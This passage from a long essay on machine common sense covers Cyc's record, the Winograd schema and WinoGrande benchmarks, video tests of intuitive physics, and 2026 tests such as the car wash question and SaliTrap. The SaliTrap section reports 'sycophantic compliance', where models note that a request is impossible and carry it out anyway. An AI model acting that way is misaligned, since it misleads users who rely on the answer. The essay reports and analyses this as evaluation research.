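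That point about counting is fair, but the prediction about reading depended on a count. In a 1991 magazine article, the break-even point was about 10 million facts, which Lenat hoped to reach in 1994 or 1995. In the 1995 report, the critical mass was a million axioms. In 2001 Lenat expected internet volunteers to bring Cyc to 100 million by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. Cyc had 15 million in 2015, when he said that the preparatory work was 95 per cent complete. The threshold had moved several times, but by that last estimate about 16 million would have been enough. Cyc later grew to about 30 million and still did not learn by reading, so the prediction failed by Lenat's own measure.

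### Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried Cyc in 1994, ten years into the project. Stanford Magazine describes him as one of the few independent experts to have interrogated it.

One of Cyc's best-developed applications that year was a search for pictures by the meaning of their captions. When a user asked for an adventurous man, it could return a picture of a rock climber even if the caption did not contain the word "adventurous". Staff had to supply the captions in Cyc's logical language. Pratt's report of the visit gives one example, "A girl is on a white lounge chair".

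Pratt had prepared a list of questions, but he hardly got to them during the session. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, a University of New Mexico web page, the program impressed him but seemed unstable and could do little outside a narrow range. He later told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning had fallen short of what was claimed for them.

In *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post, a reader of Pratt's report doubted that Cyc's growth since his 1994 visit would have made a qualitative difference. Cyc had 1.4 million assertions by the time of the post, about three times as many as Pratt had seen, but its coverage in 1994 had seemed less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. The post's figures imply that Cyc had under half a million assertions when Pratt visited, whereas Lenat reported about a million a year later. Shortly before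 the visit, the staff had cut the store to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries, which may explain part of the gap.

Lenat had expected Cyc to begin learning from text at about the time of this visit, but it was not ready to work through the visitor's list of questions. This suggests that the project was behind schedule, though one short session cannot establish what Cyc knew.

### What the customers used it for

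Cycorp relied on contracts for its income, and about half its revenue in the years before 2005 came from United States government agencies. Liu finds that the intelligence services were important customers after the September 2001 attacks. The best-documented government system is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, Cyc offered fragments of a formal query, and the analyst picked those that matched the intended meaning. Cyc then assembled the query and returned an answer with the reasoning behind it.

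The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used Cyc in much the same way to find heart patients who met a researcher's criteria. Lenat said in 2019 that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If he was right, this is the best evidence that a general store of knowledge is useful in a specialised field. But the figure comes from the seller, and it does not show how well a smaller, purpose-built system would have done.

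MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat thought Cyc was ready for wider commercial use. By then, according to WIRED, Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and a leaked document suggested that the National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats in international communications.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Outsiders could download OpenCyc, a small part of Cyc's knowledge base, from 2001, but Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, saying that people were mistaking it for all of Cyc.

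### Is common sense made of statements?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that everyday understanding is mostly skill. He applied the argument to Cyc in the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. People know how close to stand to a friend, a stranger or a superior, and they adjust the distance in a noisy room or when someone has a cold. Few could state a rule for this, and Dreyfus denied that they follow one. If a programmer wrote one down, it would need further rules about when it applies, and those would need more rules. On this view, Cyc's builders mistook a description of a skill's results for the skill itself.

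Lenat's side replied by citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had never used her hands, and had learned most of what she knew from books people read to her. Yet she was intelligent and articulate, so common sense did not seem to require a body that handles chairs and cups. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, feelings and needs.

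Madeleine's case shows that a person can gain a great deal of everyday knowledge through language, which counts against the claim that one must have handled the world to understand it. It does not count against the claim about skill, because she could have learned from sentences without storing what she learned as sentences. She could also understand the books, which Cyc could not do.

Lenat went ahead with the work anyway. He thought that philosophers would never settle what time, substance or cause really are, and that a program did not need them to, because several rough microtheories could cover the common cases of each. But Cyc could go wrong when its builders left out something obvious. It once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue, because they had told it that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue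 must keep roughly its original shape. They could add the missing fact once they saw the mistake, but they had no way to find such gaps until Cyc gave a wrong answer.

### Hand-coding and logic

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Liu acknowledges the scale of the work but finds that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc's known commercial systems, Liu finds, did jobs that companies such as Oracle and IBM did with ordinary methods, with no sign that common sense gave Cyc an advantage. Liu also repeats online accounts from former employees, who say that programmers often built answers into a project by hand when Cyc could not infer them, but warns that these accounts are unverified.

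In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus judges Cyc by its aim. He wrote that others had thought about how symbolic AI might work, but Lenat was the first "to try really hard to make it actually work". Marcus has long wanted to combine symbolic methods with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. In a 2023 paper, he and Lenat argued that language models, which are neural networks trained on text, needed explicit knowledge and reasoning like Cyc's before anyone could trust them. One can accept this argument and still agree with Liu about the results, since a goal may be right even if forty years of work did not reach it.

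Cyc showed that a team of modest size can write millions of everyday facts by hand and keep them usable. With microtheories, the team did not have to make all the facts consistent, which would have been impossible. But learning by reading never replaced writing by hand, and according to the 2023 paper, people were still checking every axiom before it went into the store. The other half of the hypothesis, that the store would cure brittleness, is less certain because nobody has published a test of Cyc on a broad set of problems that its builders had not prepared for.

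Logic served Cyc well enough as a notation for databases and for tracing an answer back to its premises. But it was too slow as a general method of reasoning, so Cyc came to depend on a thousand special modules. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, concluded that capturing the world takes more than logic, though he admitted that he had never managed to use Cyc himself.

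At the end, Lenat blamed the difficulty of translating English into logic. In a trial that Cycorp's researchers published in 2006, about half the sentences that the software translated and checked were correct. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus thought language models often understood English better than Cyc did, and hoped the models could do the translating. Liu sees a near-contradiction here, because Lenat had always said that translating a sentence takes common sense and that a neural network trained from scratch cannot have any. If these networks can now do the translation, one of those claims is wrong.

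A defender could reply that a translator does not have to be reliable if something else checks its work. In the 2006 trial, Cyc did some of the checking by testing candidate sentences against the knowledge it already had. Dividing the work this way would keep the logic and give up most of the hand-coding. We cannot tell from Cyc's history whether that would work, because the project relied on both logic and hand-coding for nearly all of those forty years.

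## What have tests of machine common sense measured?

Nobody published a broad test of Cyc, so its supporters and critics had few results to argue over. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that any program could take and anyone could mark, and by 2019 language models were passing it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how that happened. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque develop the test, and they now think it did not measure what they had hoped.

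### Changing one word

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators closely resembles one in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972, and Levesque named his test after Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two. The best-known pair is:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large."

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

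The program has to work out what "it" refers to. People see at once that the trophy is too large or the suitcase too small, because they know a thing has to be smaller than its container. The program gets only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so guessing scores 50 per cent on average.

A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, so it gets only one of the two sentences right. Any other rule that ignores the changed word also gets only one right.

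Levesque also tried to exclude the remaining shortcuts, which rely on the changed word itself. He ruled out a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. He also ruled out one about a racing car that overtook a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. He argued that without these shortcuts, a program would need everyday knowledge to do well.

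The rules made schemas slow to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the set that researchers usually report has 273 sentences.

### From 58 to 90 per cent

The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 per cent, not much better than chance. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge, but their builders had included only what the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on new problems.

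The main obstacle for such programs was analysing the sentences rather than reasoning about them. One that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84 per cent of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences. Cyc had earlier had the same difficulty turning English into logic.

Language models avoid that step. A researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which version the model rates as more probable. Many teams also used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. Kocijan and colleagues collected the scores on the 273 sentences:

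| Year | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a larger set of schemas | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1 per cent in a study that used 143 of the schemas, and 86.5 per cent in another that used the whole set. The best models had therefore reached roughly human level within three and a half years of the contest.

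Some of the success came from faults in the test. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is associated with roofs much more than with fallen trees. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent progress came from lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and test material leaking into the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Such leaks were plausible because Davis had put the schemas on the web years before anyone trained these models.

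But leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation. In June 2019 a fine-tuned model scored 89 per cent on a set of unpublished schemas, on which people score 96. GPT-3 came close to the best result without fine-tuning, whereas Elazar's criticisms concern models trained on labelled examples.

Kocijan and colleagues argue that the deeper mistake was in the reasoning behind the test. The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to do so as well. A model trained on enough text can apparently interpret them using patterns it has picked up, and its success doesn't show how much it could do with the same facts in other tasks.

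### Filtering out the easy questions

The 2019 model scored 90.1 per cent partly because of WinoGrande, a much larger set that its builders intended as a harder successor. People paid online wrote about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. The builders then tried to remove every sentence that gave its answer away, such as one that could be answered from the association between advanced rock climbing and being strong.

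They did this with a filter. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists. A sentence became a candidate for removal if more than 75 per cent of the classifiers got it right. They discarded the easiest candidates, trained new classifiers on the remaining sentences, and repeated this until 12,282 sentences were left.

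The filter evaluated each sentence separately, so it often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the surviving sentences had no partner. These sentences lost the protection that Levesque had built into the pairs, because a rule that ignores the changed word must get one sentence in each complete pair wrong but can get every unpaired sentence right.

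They also found poor questions among those that remained. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", though the sentence already gives the answer. Another, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for anyone to follow. In a third, Justin has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the test-taker can work out which of them had terrible nerves just by associating "nerves" with "anxiety".

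The first fine-tuned model scored 79.1 per cent on WinoGrande, and by 2021 a larger one had reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense reasoning over the same period.

HellaSwag, another test from 2019, uses a filter on a different task. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes the task as reading a paragraph and picking the most plausible sentence to complete it. HellaSwag's builders had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that a classifier could not tell from real ones. This kind of filter removes the clues that one generation of models can use. Later models may pick up others, so a hard test can become easy even if nobody leaks the answers.

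Multiple-choice tests with training examples have a further weakness. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) cites some evidence that models learn statistical features of a particular test that have nothing to do with the meaning of its questions. If so, a model's score should fall on a different test of everyday knowledge, for instance when a model fine-tuned on physical questions is given social ones. According to Lee, in *Does AI understand common sense?*, Ke Shen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, found significant falls of this kind with RoBERTa.

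Shen also replaced every correct answer with a wrong one. In her view, the models should then have rated all the options equally low, but they still clearly preferred one. This result is weaker evidence than the falling scores, because one wrong answer can be less absurd than another, and a multiple-choice test only requires a ranking.

Asking for reasons might separate models that understand a question from models that reach the answer some other way. Researchers have collected correct and incorrect explanations for the original Winograd schemas, and Kocijan and colleagues report that, up to 2022, models that answered correctly often could not pick out the correct explanation. They recommend longer tasks, such as answering questions about a whole document in the model's own words or carrying out a new job from spoken instructions. Few tests use such tasks because they are harder to mark.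 Davis's collection of common sense benchmarks had 157 entries in 2022, and Kocijan and colleagues found that none of the 56 text benchmarks they checked in it allowed free-form answers.

### Surprise instead of answers

Psychologists faced a harder version of this problem with infants, who cannot answer questions. They showed an infant two similar events, one of them impossible, and measured which one the infant looked at longer. In one impossible event, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen is lifted. Longer looking at this event suggests that the infant expected the ball to be there.

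In 2018 DARPA started a programme called Machine Common Sense, which supported both approaches. One part was meant to produce programs that could answer questions about everyday life, and the other programs with an infant's expectations about objects, places and people. Kocijan and colleagues cite the programme as a sign that the problem was still open even as scores on the schemas were rising.

A video model can take the infant test if it predicts what comes next. The tester measures how far the prediction is from what the video then shows, and treats this prediction error as surprise. For a pair of videos that differ only in the impossible event, the score is:

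`surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video`

The model gets the pair right if the result is positive. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption that if a model's predictions capture how the world works, plausible videos should produce less error than implausible ones.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). In training, V-JEPA sees videos with parts blanked out and learns to predict an internal description of the missing parts. A second network, the encoder, produces that description from the full video. Predicting the description instead of the pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

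The video model V-JEPA was not trained to spot impossible events, but it picked the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, two similar tests. A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video stayed close to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video did better than chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues took these results as evidence against the view that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects.

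On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA did significantly better than untrained networks when objects vanished or hung in the air without support, but not when they passed through each other or collided. Garrido and colleagues also chose how much of the video the model saw before predicting, separately for each model and kind of event, and reported the best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) fixed that amount in advance for all of GRASP, and V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent, which is chance. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, so fixing the amount may not explain the whole drop from 66 per cent. The paper's new model, which learns from physical measurements as well as video, scored 57.8 per cent.

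### A harder test and its human baseline

By 2025 IntPhys was so easy for the better models that it could not distinguish between them. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original's plain scenes with realistic ones in which the camera may move and objects stay out of sight for longer. The new test has 1,416 videos and covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through one another.

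The videos come in sets of four. In two videos from one set, a ball rolls down a path with a brick obstacle on it. In one the ball bounces off, which is possible, and in the other it carries straight on through the obstacle, which is not. The remaining two videos show the same movements without the obstacle, so carrying straight on is possible and changing course is not. Whether a movement is possible therefore depends on the obstacle, just as the right answer to a Winograd schema depends on the changed word. A model whose error is always higher when the ball changes course gets the pair without the obstacle right and the pair with it wrong.

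Three people judged each video, and the majority was right 96.4 per cent of the time. The models did far worse, including those with high scores on the first IntPhys:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |

Most of these figures are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they overstate how well the models usually do. On 344 videos held back for a final test, which each model took once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 per cent and people scored 92.4. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to those videos private, which guards against the kind of leak possible with the Winograd schemas.

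Gemini 2.5 Flash may have failed because of the crowded scenes rather than the physics, since it reached 64 per cent on the easy scenes. That explanation does not fit V-JEPA 2, which scored 54 per cent on the easy scenes and 59 on the hard ones.

Results from 2026 are a little higher but come from different methods. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of several video models to tell possible videos from impossible ones, and these classifiers scored roughly 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. Such a classifier can find information that the video model doesn't use in its own predictions. Yuan et al. (2026), in *LikePhys*, report that video-generating models improve clearly with size but still struggle with complex and chaotic motion.

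### What the error responds to

Prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small model of that name, tested in three simple simulated settings, had higher error whenever an object jumped to a random place. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested the same model and two others in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, and found that a change of colour also raised the error.

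One experiment tested V-JEPA 2 with a falling ball. The ball fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, and at the height of the platform it either stopped or kept falling. It should stop on the platform and keep falling through the gap. But the model's error, used as a measure of "surprise", was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not the platform was there. So with a platform, the error was higher when the ball landed normally than when it fell through solid matter. The error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible.

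They then used separate scenes to set a threshold of prediction error above which a video would count as impossible. A working system that used prediction error as an alarm would need such a threshold. With possible and impossible videos weighted equally, the classifications were right 53.9 per cent of the time. About 69 per cent of the possible videos were flagged as impossible, including every one in which a ball came to rest on a platform.

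A preference for one kind of motion alone cannot explain V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys, because that test also uses sets of four. But the score can hide other gaps. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) directly tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar showed the model a ball moving along a row, then hid the row and had the model predict what was in the hidden part. They compared the prediction with the encoder's descriptions of two versions of the scene, one where the ball continued and one where it had vanished.

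At the moment the ball was hidden, the model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it in 92 per cent of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, that was true in none of them. The prediction still contained a trace of the ball, but it was too weak to change the result. The same model scored 84.2 per cent on IntPhys, much of which is about hidden objects.

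Next they trained the part of the model that makes predictions on scenes in which a box closes over a ball. Before this training, the model predicted in 5 per cent of scenes that the ball was still in the box. Afterwards it did so in all of them, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3 per cent. Training on scenes without boxes also raised the score, but did not teach the model that the ball was still there. So for these models, a higher IntPhys score was not evidence of a better grasp of hidden objects.

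This finding has limits. The scenes were simple drawings, and one size of the model tracked the ball for about 1.1 seconds when most of the rest of the picture was also hidden, as it is in training. Xie and Alanwar also lengthened the model's memory by training it further on different data, so the weakness is not built into this way of predicting video.

Averaging over a whole video can also cause the opposite error, by hiding a correct response in one small part of it. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the error over the whole picture (the global measure) with the error at the exact place of the violation (the local measure). They tested a small model trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children. Early in training, the model was below chance on both measures, and the two disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. Only the local measure was right on 24 of these,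 and only the global measure on the other 19. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

### Do critics raise the bar after each success?

People who make this complaint can point to the history of the schemas. In 2011 the designers thought the test was far beyond the technology of the time. Once models passed it, the designers concluded that it had been inadequate. WinoGrande's builders began by believing that the successful models lacked common sense, and then kept the questions that simple classifiers got wrong. A test built this way will show a gap when it is released, almost regardless of what models can do.

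The complaint is fair about the filter but less fair about the verdict on the schemas, because people doubted the test before programs did well on it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that people would find clever techniques for passing the test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first programs to score well above chance. In 2013 several people, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, but the designers had no clear way to mark explanations and left them out.

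The designers of the schemas changed their minds. They had argued that a program that solved the schemas would have a fair amount of common sense knowledge and be able to reason with it, and that it could also act intelligently. Kocijan and colleagues concede that both claims turned out to be false. A pass supports the conclusion that the model can interpret pronouns of this kind in short English sentences, a real achievement that hand-written rules never came near. It provides little evidence about the many subjects that the schemas hardly touch, such as what one person believes about another's beliefs, or how string and cloth behave.

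A wider claim needs evidence that the model can use the same fact in another task. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the fact behind the trophy sentence also matters to someone loading a container, watching a video of a person packing, or programming a robot to pack. If testers agreed on such tasks before a model passed the original test, neither side could later accuse the other of changing the standard.

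## Why do language models that know everyday facts fail to apply them?

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A Mastodon user called Kévin had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

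The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, because people rarely state such things. Unstated conditions like this one gave rise to the qualification problem. A program like the Advice Taker could only use a condition that somebody had written down, whereas a language model has usually learned it in training. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and it never recommended driving. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 cases. The follow-up was a strong hint but added no new fact about cars, so the model could connect what it already knew with the errand once someone pointed to it.

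Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger trial for Opper, which sells access to models. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk". Over ten tries each, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Some wrong answers came close, such as Claude Opus 4.5's advice to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". Other models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to where the car was. Two of Perplexity's models recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

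Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question by choosing between two buttons, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models scored higher. The people who answered wrongly surely know that a car wash needs a car, but they may have clicked carelessly or imagined that the car was already there. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks the knowledge.

Some experts thought the question showed very little. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay attributed the failures mostly to small models and to models with "thinking" switched off, which answer without first working through the problem in writing. Wunderlich's results fit this only loosely, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten, and Kimi K2 Thinking only twice. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that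 the question no longer works because models have since learned it from the internet. That may be true of some models. In later polls by Opper, Claude Fable 5 recommended driving and Grok 4.3 recommended walking, and in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 recommended walking while three other models recommended driving. These are single answers, so they show only that the mistake had not disappeared. Still, a correct answer to this question is now weak evidence of common sense, because the model may remember it from the internet.

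### A hundred questions of the same kind

A wider set of questions reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March, contains 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. Each category is designed to elicit a particular shortcut. One question asks whether someone whose boat needs repairing should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Other categories cover sarcasm, stereotypes, nested negations and things that are not visible from where the observer is standing.

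Tang tested eight models from two companies, counting a pair as two models if the same system ran with and without extended thinking:

| Model | Correct answers | Questions right on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
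| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The models did worst on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be brought along, and on questions about what an observer can see. They averaged 40 per cent on each type. They did best on exponential growth, at 95 per cent, perhaps because puzzles about lily pads that double every day are common in training data.

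Extended thinking added only about three percentage points overall. It seemed to help in some categories and harm in others, which Tang calls an "overthinking paradox", but the category results rest on very few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300, which fits three runs. If there were three, each model gave 15 answers per category, and GPT-5.4's fall of 27 points on everyday physics questions is a difference of four answers. On questions like the car wash, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right with thinking, and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer.

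Tang designed the questions to be trivial for any adult, but nobody tested them on a sample of people. The car wash question seemed trivial too, and more than a quarter of the people asked got it wrong. On three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave a correct answer. Without human answers, we can't tell whether the models have a blind spot or those three questions are faulty.

Tang concludes that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to activate it. BrainBench can't establish this because it doesn't test for that knowledge separately.

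### Impossible requests hidden among numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, did ask for it separately. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible requests, each written as an ordinary planning problem with about six numbers. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time and at 8 yuan a trip, and the user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would pour out through the bottom of the funnel.

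The requests fall into four kinds:

| Kind of trap | Requests | Example | Avoided by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 30.3% |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 45.7% |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying to raise the mark in an exam already taken | 62.5% |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens | 63.1% |

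An answer avoids the trap if it identifies the impossibility and does not then give a plan or result as though the task were possible. Another model judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8 per cent of the traps overall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 avoided between 41 and 46 per cent. The other eight avoided less than 30 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 per cent.

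Wu and colleagues describe missing prerequisites as consistently the hardest kind, but GPT-5.5 avoided these more often than any other kind. They also found that models did worse on requests with more numbers in them, but they compared different requests, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers. A cleaner test would add or remove numbers in the same request and change nothing else.

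Wu and colleagues chose requests that models had failed, so the scores, including Claude Opus 4.7's 54.8 per cent, don't measure how well models handle everyday requests. Software passed each draft request to one of four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model missed the trap and the request sounded natural, the draft could go into the benchmark. If the model avoided the trap, the software rewrote the draft to hide it better. This procedure may also make those four models look worse than the other eight, whose mistakes didn't affect the selection.

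The 12 models did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The most capable models tended to do best on SaliTrap, so these newer ones might well score higher, but we can't tell from older models' scores.

### Naming the problem and complying anyway

Many of the failed answers did mention the problem. Wu and colleagues have a separate category, sycophantic compliance, for answers that mention the impossibility early on and then do what the user asked. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this on 44.0 per cent of all requests and avoided the trap on 27.1 per cent.

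They also report an index, which compares these answers with those that get absorbed in the numbers and mention the problem only late:

`index = named early and complied / (named early and complied + named late)`

GLM-5.1 scores 86.2 per cent on this index and Kimi-K2 scores 81.8. Wu and colleagues describe the index as how often a model complies once it has recognised the trap, but the denominator leaves out every answer in which the model recognised the trap and declined the task. With those answers included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56 per cent of the cases where it recognised the problem at any point, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 falls from 53 per cent to about 17.

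The fault is common in GLM-5.1 and fairly rare in Claude Opus 4.7, and it is not always serious. An answer that warns the user about the funnel and then works out the trips for a sealed container could count as compliance under the judge's instructions, but it might be just what the user needs. An answer that mentions the leak in passing and then presents a schedule for four workers would be useless.

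In both cases, the model has detected the problem in the sense of writing it down, but the rest of the answer takes it into account in only one. A chat assistant gets no second chance to notice the problem, whereas an agent that walked to the car wash would find that the car wasn't there.

### Removing the task

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had the missing knowledge. They took every answer from four models that had named the problem and complied, and asked again in three ways. One version added a hint that the task might be impossible. Another announced that the request was a trap. The last dropped the request altogether and asked only whether the underlying statement was physically realistic, with no trips, prices or deadlines. The table gives the share of these answers that became correct:

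| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Trap announced | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Task removed | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

They concluded that the models have the knowledge but that the way the task is presented suppresses it. This is hardly surprising for the answers they tested, since each had already named the problem. The experiment left out the answers that never mentioned the problem, which are the ones that raise doubt about whether the model knew. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, named the problem and then complied on only 16 per cent of requests. On about 60 per cent, it focused on the numbers and mentioned the problem late or not at all.

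The questions also contained a large hint, because asking whether a funnel can hold loose sand mentions only the two relevant things. Most of the difficulty in the original request was picking out those two things from among the weights and prices.

### What prompting changes

If a model knows the relevant facts, the right instruction might get it to use them. Wu and colleagues told two models to first check whether the tools and materials could do the job. The share of traps avoided rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are large gains from one added paragraph, but both models still failed on more than two in five requests. Requiring a model to start with a one-sentence verdict on feasibility helped less, perhaps because it can write the verdict and then ignore it.

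Jo's car wash experiment distinguishes giving a model facts from getting it to use them. When told that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. When the prompt left out these facts but required the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and as getting the person there in the other three.

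Jo's explanation is that a language model produces each word based on the text so far. When a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, a recommendation to walk no longer fits once the answer says "get your car to the car wash". If nothing makes the model write this down, it goes straight from the short distance to recommending a walk.

How well the remedy works depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same four-step instruction worked in 100 out of 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was the whole prompt. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it worked in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Each study used one question and one model, so they can't show how well the instruction works on other questions or models.

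### Questions that have no answer

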